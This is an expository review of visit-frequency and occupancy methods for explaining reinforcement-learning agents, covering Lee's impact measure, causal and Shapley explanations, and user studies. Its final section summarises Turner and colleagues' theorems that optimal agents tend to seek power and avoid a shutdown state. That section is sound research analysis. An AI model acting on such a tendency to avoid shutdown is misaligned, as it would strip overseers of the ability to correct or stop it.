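The first factor is the first-occupancy score of Moskovitz and colleagues. It also equals ρ⁻(s*), because the anterior part of a run contains at most one visit to s*.

Lee's algorithm computes one anterior table and two posterior tables for every candidate state, then picks the state with the highest impact. The shorter formula needs only two sets of values and one successor table M for policy A to cover all the states. The discounted visits to a state s from the start of a run, ρ(s), equal the expected discount at the first arrival in s times M(s, s), the discounted visits to s in a run that starts there. The expected discount at the first arrival is therefore ρ(s)/M(s, s),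 which is 1.51/1.68 = 0.9 for the workshop and 6.81/10 = 0.681 for the dock.

The full tables still help with explanation because they show how the agent would spend its time. They can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as energy use. At the earlier rates of one unit per step in the hall and three in the workshop, the robot uses 2.5 units after first reaching the workshop if it stays with A and 15.8 if it switches to B. Comparing such totals is useful when neither policy is simply better. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* deals with this kind of choice, between policies for the same task that weight several objectives differently.

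### Two rival measures

Lee compares impact with two simpler ways of choosing a state. The Q-value difference is the loss from taking B's action once and following A afterwards. The value difference is |V_A(s) − V_B(s)|, the gap between following A forever and following B forever from that state. For the robot, the three measures are:

| State | Q-value difference | Value difference | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
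| Hall | 0 | 10.03 | 10.03 |
| Workshop | 2.12 | 11.15 | 10.03 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Policy A randomises in the workshop, so the 2.12 compares going back with the average of A's two moves.)

Lee objects that both alternatives don't account for how likely the agent is to reach the state. If two policies differ greatly in a room that the robot never enters, either alternative might select that room, whereas impact would give it a score of zero.

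Ranking states by impact is right for explaining a difference in expected return, but less suitable for finding rare disasters. If policy A has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a state where B would lose 1,000 more than A, the impact of that state is at most 0.1, and a common state with a trivial value difference could rank higher. Ranking by value difference alone would put the rare state first.

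### The grid experiment

Lee first tested the measures on a grid with four columns and three rows, a standard example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Cells are written as (column, row). The agent starts at (0, 0), and the goal, in the opposite corner at (3, 2), gives a reward of 1. A lava cell next to the goal, at (3, 1), gives a reward of −1. Reaching either cell ends the run. The cell at (1, 1) is blocked. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

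The optimal policy goes up the first column and then along the top row, well away from the lava. If a slip takes the agent to (1, 0), it turns back towards the start. At (2, 1), beside the lava, it pushes into the blocked cell, so a slip can only move it up or down. The rival policy takes the shortest path. From (1, 0) it continues along the bottom row and then goes up past the lava.

These are the scores that Lee reports for the start and the four cells where the policies choose different actions:

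| Cell | Q-value difference | Value difference | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), the start | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| (1, 0) | 0.038 | 0.191 | 0.029 |
| (2, 0) | 0.045 | 0.146 | 0.008 |
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.000 |
| (2, 1) | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.008 |

Lee writes that the two rival measures, the Q-value difference and the value difference, both select (2, 1), while impact selects (1, 0). The scores support this for the Q-value difference, but the value difference is highest at (1, 0), the cell that impact selects. The 0.081 that Lee quotes for the value difference is its score at (2, 1). The sample explanations for the two measures also have their wording swapped, so the one-step comparison is described as permanent.

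The experiment therefore doesn't show that choosing a state by impact gives a better state than choosing by value difference, but it does show why the two can disagree. The cell at (3, 0) has almost the largest value difference on the grid, but its impact is zero because the optimal policy never takes the agent there.

The impact of zero reported for the start cell is a mistake. Switching at the start means following the second policy for the whole run, so the impact there must equal the difference in value between the two policies, 0.029. That is almost the same as the impact at (1, 0). Lee's general recurrence for posterior occupancy includes runs that begin in the chosen state, but the version for a change of policy leaves them out, which would explain the zero.

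The occupancies used to compute the score for (1, 0) are a better explanation than the score itself. They also show a problem with the stated rewards.

| Discounted visits after first reaching (1, 0) | Optimal policy | Shortest path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 0.142 | 0.127 |
| Lava | 0 | 0.020 |
| All other cells | 1.16 | 0.61 |

Switching to the shortest path saves almost half the remaining steps, but about one in seven discounted endings is then in the lava. A person can weigh these two facts against each other, but couldn't do so if told only that the difference is 0.029.

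Lee gives the reward for each ordinary step as −0.04, but with that value the table implies an impact of 0.013. A reward of −0.01 gives 0.029, which matches the reported score. The reported optimal policy also fits the smaller penalty. The occupancies imply a discount factor of 0.99. With that factor and a reward of −0.04, going up from (2, 1) is worth about 0.66 and pushing into the blocked cell only 0.52, so the policy that Lee calls optimal would not be optimal. A reward of −0.01 is therefore the better choice for repeating the experiment.

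### The blackjack experiment

In the second experiment, Lee compares the optimal policy for blackjack with one that copies the dealer, taking cards until reaching at least 17. Lee names (16, 10), a player's total of 16 against a dealer's 10, as the state with the highest impact, but the chart and the sample explanation use (16, 5).

Only the second can be right under the usual rules. Against a 10, the best play on an ordinary 16 is to take a card, and so is the dealer's rule. Both policies then stop on any total from 17 to 21, so they play the rest of the hand identically and the impact is zero. Against a 5, the optimal policy stops and the dealer's rule takes a card. Lee's chart gives the results:

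| Result from (16, 5) | Optimal policy | Dealer's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 42% | 25% |
| Draw | 0% | 4% |
| Lose by going over 21 | 0% | 62% |
| Lose in another way | 58% | 8% |

The player is in a weak position under either policy. Copying the dealer makes it worse, mostly because taking a card on 16 usually ends the hand at once.

The impact of 0.029 in the sample explanation may have carried over from the earlier grid example, which has the same figure. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value gap at (16, 5) is about 0.29. The dealer shows a 5 in about one hand in 13, so even if the player always reached 16, the impact would be at most 0.29/13, or about 0.022.

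### Where the policies disagree

The hall and the workshop both have an impact of 10.03 for the robot, although the two policies act identically in the hall. An explanation could therefore lead the owner to think that switching matters most in the hall, where there is nothing to fix.

The hall has an impact, even though the policies agree there, because the switch is permanent. A robot that changes to policy B in the hall still follows B in the workshop, where the policies disagree, so the hall's impact includes the effect of a decision made one step later. Any state that lies on every route to a disagreement can have an impact for the same reason, and the impact of the start of a run always equals the whole difference between the two policies. The impacts of separate states therefore don't add up to the total difference. Those of the hall and the workshop add up to 20.06, twice the return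 that the owner would lose.

The value difference has the same weakness, and in a different building it would even give the wrong room the higher score. The Q-value difference is zero wherever the policies act alike, so it can't produce this error, but it doesn't account for how often the agent faces the decision.

Combining the two ideas avoids both problems. By the performance difference lemma, with policy A as the reference, the impact of a switch equals the sum of B's one-step losses, each weighted by how often B makes that choice after the switch. From the first arrival in the workshop onwards, policy B makes 4.737 discounted decisions there, including the one on arrival. Each loses 2.118 compared with A, so the impact is 10.03. The calculation is the same if the robot switches in the hall instead, and the hall contributes nothing in either case. An owner could use impact to measure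 the loss from a switch, and this sum to find which decisions cause it.

Lee's algorithm selects the state with the highest impact, which works when the first policy is optimal, as in both experiments. Suppose the owner instead compares policy A with the better policy of always going on to the dock. Switching then gains 1.91 in the hall or the workshop, so both have an impact of −1.91, and the algorithm would select the dock, where switching has no effect. Ranking states by the absolute value of the impact would prevent this.

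### What the switch establishes about causes

Lee describes the comparison in the language of causal inference. Judea Pearl's do-operator stands for setting a variable by intervention, as opposed to merely observing its value. Lee applies it to the policy after the first arrival, and compares

E[ Y | do(A, then A) ]  with  E[ Y | do(A, then B) ],

where Y is the reward from that point on.

If the transition matrix is correct, this is a sound causal comparison. The two groups of runs have the same history up to s* and differ only in the policy used afterwards, so the policy must account for the difference in reward. As noted earlier, reward shaping doesn't affect this comparison.

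The cause in this comparison is the change of policy from s* onwards, and the state only marks when the change happens. To show that the hall causes the robot's success, one would have to alter the hall, or keep the robot out of it, and see what followed. The result for the hall is therefore a true causal claim about switching policies, but it is misleading if used to explain where policy B goes wrong.

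Lee calls the method counterfactual, but in Pearl's scheme, as Lee summarises it, a difference in expected outcomes between two courses of action belongs to the level of intervention, below counterfactuals. A counterfactual in the strict sense concerns a particular run. If the robot went straight to the dock and earned 7.2, switching to B in the workshop would have earned it 11.94 less in that run. If it went back to the hall once and earned 4.93, the difference would have been 9.67. The impact of 10.03 is the average of these differences over all such runs.

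The single-run figures are available here because policy B always gives the robot the same route. On the grid, one would also have to decide whether the agent would have slipped at the same moments under the other policy, which the transition probabilities don't determine.

### Agents without a known model

Lee acknowledges that the method works only for problems with finitely many states. It also needs the transition probabilities. For continuous problems, Lee suggests dividing the states into hand-designed groups and then sampling, or approximating the occupancies with importance sampling.

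With a simulator, the owner can estimate an impact directly by running the agent under policy A until it first reaches s*, continuing half of the runs with A and half with B, and comparing the discounted rewards. For the robot's workshop, 1,000 runs of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.07. Searching thousands of states for the highest impact would take far more runs, and very few of them would reach the states that policy A seldom visits.

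Reading the values from the agents' neural networks would take much less computation, but another part of Lee's dissertation, joint work with several colleagues, shows why this is risky. They trained deep Q-networks to play Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by covering every stretch of corridor. They then made small changes to the game. They removed enemies or moved one along its path, added a stretch of corridor, marked some stretches as already covered, or started the player in a different place.

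The networks always overestimated the value of states outside their usual play. When the agents started in a new place, or with some stretches already covered, they mostly stood still and often lost without completing a single stretch. Longer training didn't help. Starting each training run with 50 random actions helped the most, and nearly doubled the return in the altered games.

Impact depends on value estimates in this kind of unfamiliar situation. Policy A may bring the agent to a state that rarely came up when policy B's network was trained, and the method then needs B's value there. If B's network overestimates this value, the computed impact will be too small, and the agent may appear to lose nothing by switching to B when the switch would leave it standing still.

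### Causes of a decision

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) build a causal model of the calculation that produces an optimal policy, with the rewards, transition probabilities and values as its variables. To explain why an agent chose one action over another, they change some of these variables and check whether the choice would change. In a second model, they hold the policy fixed and change features of the current state instead.

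The definition of cause comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a variable is a cause of the decision if changing its value would change the decision, perhaps only after some other variables have also changed. Those other variables are the witness set. If the smallest witness set has k members, the variable's responsibility is 1/(1 + k).

The robot's best policy is to continue from the workshop to the dock, because the rewards satisfy the earlier condition, 1.9 r(D) ≥ r(H) + 0.9 r(W). Suppose each reward could have been −1, 0 or 1. Changing the dock's reward from 1 to −1 is enough to make the robot go back, so that reward has a responsibility of 1. Changing only the hall's or only the workshop's reward would not be enough. If the dock's reward were 0, however, raising either of the other two to 1 would make the robot go back, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

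The result depends on the alternatives the analyst allows. If a reward could also have been 3, changing the hall's or the workshop's reward alone would be enough, and all three responsibilities would be 1. Lee's method similarly depends on the choice of policy B. Many states will look important if B is a poor policy, and none will if B is almost identical to A.

Nashed and colleagues state that their explanations can account for the choice of an action but not for its outcome. Impact instead measures how a change of policy affects the outcome, taking both policies as given. An owner who asked why the robot heads for the dock would want the responsibilities, while one who asked what would happen under policy B would want the posterior occupancies.

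The causal models are exact for problems with a fixed number of steps. For other problems, Nashed and colleagues stop the calculation at a horizon and remove its loops. Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, so their main algorithm, MeanRESP, can also sample combinations at random. MeanRESP averages responsibility over many witness sets, so its scores differ from the simple fractions above.

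### Evidence from users

Lee reports no user study, so there is no direct evidence that explanations based on impact help anyone understand or choose a policy. Nashed and colleagues ran two studies of about 200 people each. In the first, participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. For each manoeuvre, they ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each one would help someone understand the car's behaviour.

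| Rank | Method | What the explanation cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint 1st | causal | features of the current state |
| Joint 1st | causal | features of influential future states |
| 3rd | heuristic | features of the current state |
| Joint 4th | causal | rewards |
| Joint 4th | causal | transitions |
| 6th | heuristic, adapted from Khan and colleagues | rewards |
| 7th | heuristic | transitions |

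Nashed and colleagues conclude that people prefer causal explanations. Among explanations that cited the same kind of information, the causal one always ranked higher. But a heuristic explanation that mentioned the current state ranked above causal ones that mentioned rewards or transitions, so the kind of information also mattered.

The low rank of the method from Khan and colleagues is weak evidence against occupancies. Every explanation in the study used the same template, "The car did this because ...", which leaves out the comparison of visit frequencies that the original sentences contained. Explanations that cited future states tied for first. Participants also gave opinions of the explanations without having to use them, and Nashed and colleagues note that the simulation was not very realistic.

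In the second study, participants rated single explanations, either as passengers or as drivers who could signal that they wanted to take over. The two groups differed reliably only in their ratings of explanations that cited future states. Whether people can intervene may therefore affect what they want to know about an agent's future.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) tested a way of comparing policies on a task closer to the owner's. Their method finds states where two agents choose different actions and builds a summary from them, which excludes states like the robot's hall, where both policies do the same thing. In their user studies, people who saw these summaries identified the better agent more accurately than people who saw a separate summary of each agent, made with an existing method, HIGHLIGHTS.

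## Visit frequencies as summaries of an agent's behaviour

Someone who has just bought a robot may have no second policy to compare it with and no particular decision to question. They want to know how the robot generally behaves, including where it spends its time, what it does well and where it gets into trouble. Visit frequencies can help identify the moments worth watching, or they can serve as weights in another kind of explanation.

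### Frequent and infrequent situations

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, choose moments from an agent's recorded history and show them to people as short video clips. Their program counts how often the agent visited each state, without discounting, and classifies the most visited states as frequent situations and the least visited as infrequent ones.

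Summaries of an agent's behaviour can also include other kinds of moment. A state is "certain" if the agent nearly always took the same action there, and "uncertain" if it spread its choices across several actions. A maximum is a state whose value is at least as high as that of every state that can follow it, and a minimum is one whose value is no higher than that of any state that can follow it. Another type of clip follows the agent along its most likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

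In the earlier 50-step log under policy A, the robot spent about 46 steps in the dock and about two each in the hall and the workshop. A clip of the most frequent situation would show the robot sitting in the dock. The robot makes its only real decision in the workshop, so a viewer would have to watch an infrequent situation to see it.

Infrequent situations are harder to interpret than frequent ones. A low visit count may mean that the agent explored the situation too little, that it learned to avoid it, or that the environment seldom produces it.

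### What viewers learned from the clips

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the clips on Frogger, a video game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river by jumping on logs. The player completes a level by getting two frogs home, and the next level is faster. They trained three agents by Q-learning. The "optimized" agent had carefully tuned vision. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from much further away, which made it too cautious. The "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others, and never got a frog home.

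| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

These figures come from 2,000 test games per agent. The visit counts also included 2,000 training games, so they describe the agent's whole history and not just its final policy. The clips came only from the test games. Each lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, and most videos had four clips. To avoid repetition, the program gave priority to clips from moments with very different game scores.

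Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw videos made by six of the eleven selection methods, with all three agents side by side. The participants judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

The table below shows how far the average answers about the three agents' relative abilities differed from the agents' relative performance. Zero is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible difference.

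| Clips shown | Level it can reach | Need for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Certain situations | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Two minima and two maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One path from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only clips of frequent situations judged correctly how far each agent could get but were misled about which agents needed help, and the reverse was true for people who saw only infrequent situations. Those who saw both kinds answered both questions well. When more kinds of clip were added, people who saw one of each judged the agents poorly and were the least confident in their answers.

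These results don't show that frequency is better than the alternatives, although Sequeira and Gervasio single it out as a useful dimension. Three other methods in the table did about as well on both questions, and one of them used a single clip. The scores compare group averages and have no error bars, so small differences between them mean little.

The scoring could also penalize sensible answers. It measured an agent's need for practice in a region by its deaths there. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never jumped in, so a viewer who said it needed practice there would have been marked wrong, even though Sequeira and Gervasio say that jumping onto the logs was its greatest difficulty.

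### Visits as weights in Shapley explanations

A second way to describe an agent is to ask which parts of its input affect what it does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, split the state into features, such as a robot's coordinates, and divide the credit for the agent's behaviour or return among them. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. With two features, let c be the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in brackets. The contribution of feature 1 is then

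φ₁ = ½ [c(1) − c(none)] + ½ [c(1, 2) − c(2)].

Feature 1's contribution is the average of the change from revealing it when feature 2 is hidden and the change from revealing it when feature 2 is known. The two features' contributions add up to c(1, 2) − c(none).

A policy needs the whole state as input, so when some features are hidden, the method represents the agent's behaviour by averaging the policy over all states that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call these weights the conditional steady-state distribution. The weights are undiscounted and leave out terminal states.

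Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car passes each sign once, so each has a weight of 1/2. With direction and distance both hidden, the probability of turning right is 1/2. Either feature is enough to identify the sign, so revealing either one at the first sign raises the probability to 1. The two features share this increase of 0.5 equally, so each contributes 0.25.

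Discounting would weight the signs in the ratio 1 to γ. At γ = 0.9 the first sign has 53% of the weight, so the probability of turning right with both features hidden is 0.53 and the features' contributions fall to 0.24 each but remain equal.

The division of credit can change when signs share a feature. Suppose a third sign points right and also gives 2 miles. At the second sign, direction still identifies the correct turn, but distance leaves two possibilities. These are the contributions to turning left there:

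| Weights of the three signs | Direction | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undiscounted, 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.583 | 0.083 |
| γ = 0.9, 1 : 0.9 : 0.81 | 0.571 | 0.097 |
| γ = 0.5, 1 : 0.5 : 0.25 | 0.524 | 0.190 |

At γ = 0.5, distance gets more than twice as much credit as it does without discounting, although the car drives the same way. A reading of 2 miles is now more likely to have come from the second sign, because the third comes later and has less weight.

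Undiscounted weights suit someone who has to guess a hidden feature, since they would meet the signs as often as the car does. These weights fail for the robot if its runs never end. It spends none of its long-run time in the hall or the workshop, so averaging over the states that match "not in the dock" would mean dividing by zero. Discounted weights avoid this. Treating the dock as a terminal state would too, and would give the hall and the workshop equal weight.

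Like the discount factor, the method used to fill in hidden features affects the result. If they are drawn only from visited states that match the known features, distance gets half the credit in the two-sign example, even if the car's program uses only the arrow. If they are drawn from all visited states, direction gets the full 0.5 and distance gets nothing. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method because the second can create impossible states, such as a sign that points right and gives 2 miles. But an engineer who wants to know which sensor the car relies on would get a better answer from the second.

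Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to an action's probability always average to zero over the agent's visits, so this average cannot summarise the agent's behaviour. In the two-sign example, direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first sign and −0.25 at the second. Discounted weights also give an average of zero, provided that the same weights are used to fill in the hidden features. Using different weights for averaging and for filling in features would give a nonzero result, but it would reflect only the difference between the weights.

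Contributions to expected return don't have to cancel. The 2023 paper calculates them by hiding a feature in every state, working out the effect on the return from each state, and averaging these effects over the agent's visits. In one small grid, this gives 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. The paper mentions weighting states by the start distribution instead, but argues that this would give too much weight to the first states. One advantage of the start distribution is that the contributions would add up to the change in J, the return that the agent was trained to maximise.

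Such numbers are easy to over-interpret. In the 2023 paper, the contributions of the two coordinates in a taxi problem were accidentally swapped, and the text included plausible reasons for the swapped values. Beechey and colleagues corrected the error in 2025 and called for user studies and ways to test the interpretations people base on these values.

Calculating the contributions exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate them instead. The networks learn from states the agent visits while following its policy, so how often it visits a state also affects how accurate the estimates there are likely to be.

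### Behaviour as a function of the policy

Neither video clips nor feature contributions let the owner name a pattern and find out how strongly the agent shows it. For this purpose, *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a behaviour measure, defined as any function m that takes a policy and returns a single number, with higher numbers meaning more of the behaviour.

One example is a music recommender that plays the same song in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable answer to each request, so no single choice needs explaining, but the frequency is strange.

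The share of discounted time that an agent spends in a set of states C is a behaviour measure in this sense:

m(π) = Σ_{s in C} d(s).

Once the environment, the start distribution and γ are fixed, each policy gives one number between 0 and 1. If C contains only the dock and the robot goes on from the workshop with probability p, the measure is

m = 0.81p / (0.19 + 0.81p).

The normalised discounted occupancy of the dock is 0 for a robot that always goes back, 0.681 for policy A and 0.81 for a robot that always goes on. It equals the expected return when the reward is 1 − γ in the dock and 0 elsewhere, so any method that explains expected return can explain this behaviour by using that reward.

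Rachum and colleagues instead recommend averaging some function of the agent's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. To measure a simulated car's tendency to crash, for example, they picked six situations in which a particular action had led to a collision two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions. This measure requires no transition matrix or new runs, and it is easy to differentiate, which helps trace a behaviour back to the training data.

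For the robot, such a measure could be p, the probability of going on from the workshop. If staff started every run in the dock, p would still be 1/2 under policy A, but the share of time in the dock would rise from 0.681 to 1. The share changes because occupancy depends on where runs start and the rest of the environment, while p depends only on the policy.

Unlike occupancy, the fixed measure can include observations the agent never meets, where its action probabilities may be arbitrary. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest density ratios as a possible remedy, which would bring visit frequencies back into the calculation. So far they have formulated the question but have not built a method that explains a chosen behaviour.

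### Order and memory

Some behaviours depend on the order of events. Rachum and colleagues give the example of overtaking, in which a car moves left, speeds up and then moves back to the right. The time the car spends in each lane doesn't show whether it does these things in that order.

Suppose an inspection robot starts in a lobby, visits either the kitchen or the office, returns to the lobby and makes a second visit, which ends the run. The owner wants it to visit the kitchen first and the office second. Three robots could have these results at γ = 0.9:

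| Robot | Kitchen occupancy | Office occupancy | Chance of kitchen, then office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the first room at random, then visits the other | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1/2 |
| Picks the first room at random, then visits it again | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Picks at random both times | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1/4 |

No function of these occupancies can give the right answer for all three robots. The first two have memory, so this is another case of different agents with equal occupancies. If the owner knew that the robot had no memory, they could use the occupancies to work out its probability q of choosing the kitchen, and the chance of the required order would be q(1 − q). But that chance is not a weighted sum of occupancies, so no reward for being in a room or choosing one can measure it.

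Including in the state a note of whether the robot has already been to the kitchen solves this problem. "In the office, having been to the kitchen" then becomes a separate state. Its occupancy is 0.729 times the probability that the robot follows the required order, or 0.36, 0 and 0.18 for the three robots. The owner can add the note to a log afterwards without changing the robot. If the robot can also read the note, a policy that looks only at the current state can follow the required order every time, compared with at most a quarter of runs without the note.

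Recording more of the agent's history in the state increases the number of states. Checking whether the agent visits ten places in one chosen order takes a progress counter with 11 values, which multiplies the number of states by up to 11. Recording which of the ten places the agent has visited takes 1,024 values, and recording the order of the first visits takes 9,864,101. The same amount of data is then spread over many more states, most of which may never occur in the log. The counter adds far fewer states, but only someone who already knows which order to look for can use it.

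### Choosing what counts as a state

The usefulness of visit counts depends on how the states are defined. If a robot's state is a camera image, almost every image in its log will appear only once, so the counts won't distinguish common situations from rare ones. Someone has to group similar images before counting them.

Sequeira and Gervasio avoided this problem by giving their Frogger agents only four features, one for what was visible in each direction. Each feature had six possible values, such as a car, a log or water, so there were at most 1,296 states. But the states did not record the frog's position, so a frog with nothing visible around it could be in several parts of the screen. This may be one reason why clips of frequent situations gave people a poor idea of where the high-vision agent spent its time.

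The agents' range of vision also affected the grouping. The optimized agent recorded a car ahead only if it was within 40 pixels, or one jump, while the high-vision agent recorded it within 120 pixels. The two agents could therefore be in different states at the same position on the same road, so a difference between their visit counts could come from what they saw as well as from what they did.

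Grouping can also change which situation looks typical. The dock has the robot's highest occupancy, 6.81. If the owner's map divided the dock into ten bays and the robot spent equal time in each, every bay would have an occupancy of 0.68. The hall, at 1.68, would then have the highest occupancy, even though the robot's route through the building would be the same.

Computing the occupancies before grouping the states is safest, because the occupancy of a group is exactly the sum of its members' occupancies. The hall and the workshop have a combined occupancy of 3.19. If the owner first merged them into one state called "outside", the robot would leave that state on one step in four, averaged over complete runs, and the balance equation would give 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 3.08. The merged model would also give the robot a one in four chance of reaching the dock on its first step, which is impossible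 because the robot has to go through the workshop to get there.

Shapley contributions depend on how the state is divided into features in much the same way. If the self-driving car had a second sensor that read the same arrow, the 0.5 in the two-sign example would be divided among three features. The contribution of distance would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and the two arrow readings would together contribute 0.33. For inputs with thousands of features, such as images, Beechey and colleagues suggest calculating contributions for groups of features, which would make the results easier to read and faster to compute. The choice of groups would determine which parts of the image can receive credit.

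When states are grouped automatically, a group's visit count explains an agent's behaviour only if someone can say what the states in that group have in common. Sequeira and Gervasio describe earlier work that clustered the states of Atari games, and other work that reduced a neural network's policy to a small set of discrete states. They think people without technical training would struggle to understand the clusters, and that the discrete states were hard to interpret.

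## Predicting where optimised agents go

The methods so far describe an agent that already exists. An owner may also want to know where an agent will go before anyone has trained it, or when its reward only approximates what the owner wants. Occupancies help because the feasible ones form a polytope that doesn't depend on the reward. The reward only determines which points in the polytope are optimal.

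### Counting the futures open to an agent

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what optimal agents have in common across many reward functions. For each state s, they collect the visit distributions of all deterministic policies starting from s. Each visit distribution f is the row for s in a policy's successor representation. For any reward r, the best return from s is the largest value of Σ f(s′) r(s′) over these distributions.

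Their measure of power treats it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It averages the best return over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − r(s) ].

Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Together they replace the occupancy ρ with a normalised version of K, the count that includes only arrivals.

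Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to room X. The right path leads to a lobby, and from there the agent has to go on to room Y or room Z. The agent can never leave X, Y or Z once it enters. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The power of room X is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the lobby is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

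Going right is better when

(1 − γ) r(lobby) + γ max(r(Y), r(Z)) > r(X).

Since r(X) is uniform, the probability that it falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number. The probability that going right is optimal is therefore the average of the left side, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6. It is 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. In that limit the lobby's reward no longer affects the choice, and the agent goes to whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward. The limit is the same whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

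### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues also have an argument that works without independent draws. Here it is for the fork, with an agent that maximises its average reward per step.

1. The agent is optimal for its reward function, so only the reward of the room where it ends up matters.
2. Exchanging X and Y turns the only ending on the left into one of the endings on the right. The set of endings on the right therefore contains a copy of the set on the left.
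3. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, X has a higher reward than Y and Z. Exchanging the rewards of X and Y then gives Y the highest reward, which makes going right strictly better.
4. The exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right.
5. Among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many therefore favour right as favour left.

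Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements an orbit. In their theorems, "most reward functions" means most members of every orbit, ignoring ties. If the five states at the fork have five different rewards, 80 of the 120 arrangements favour right and 40 favour left. More favour right because room Z has no counterpart on the left.

A version of the theorem for discounted rewards requires whole paths to match, including their timing. The fork doesn't meet this requirement, because the lobby makes the right path one step longer. The version for average reward doesn't depend on anything temporary, so it applies to many more environments.

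The best-known consequence concerns shutdown, which designers often represent as a terminal state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could also stay forever in any one of a thousand other states, and each state's reward were drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown would be the best ending for only one reward function in 1,001. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but varying the reward. Most reward functions make it optimal on average not to die immediately, even though most look nothing like the game's score. The theorem concerns where agents stay, so it doesn't rule out their passing through a particular state on the way.

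The theorem makes no prediction for the robot, because its two options are to stay in the dock or to go back and forth between the hall and the workshop forever, and neither pattern of visits is a copy of the other. With independent uniform rewards, each option is optimal with probability 1/2 at any γ. If the robot could also wait in the hall or in the workshop, it would have three places to stay, and the dock would be optimal for average reward with probability 1/3.

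More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example at γ = 1. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power averages the best returns and so depends on their size, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which action leads to the highest return.

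### From most reward functions to a particular agent

The first premise assumes an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption. It considers any procedure that chooses between sets of outcomes according to some parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the parameter can change its choice from A to B. In one example, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 for any other number changes the choice from A to B, and five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that chooses A for every parameter value is not retargetable.

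Even an agent trained so badly that it always ended up in the room with the lowest reward would go right at the fork for two-thirds of the reward arrangements, because two of the three rooms are on the right. The tendency to go right therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side and the agent's sensitivity to its reward, and does not require skill or an interest in having options. But an agent that never tried the right path during training might go left whatever the rewards on the right were, so researchers have to check whether each training method is retargetable.

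Rewards raise a harder problem, because designers don't choose them by shuffling numbers among states. The robot's owner gave the dock the highest reward so that the robot would go there and stay. Adding a thousand other places to wait, each with zero reward, would not change its best policy. Turner and colleagues concede that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that avoiding harmful incentives may still be difficult, since so many rearrangements create them. This argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't give a probability for any particular agent.

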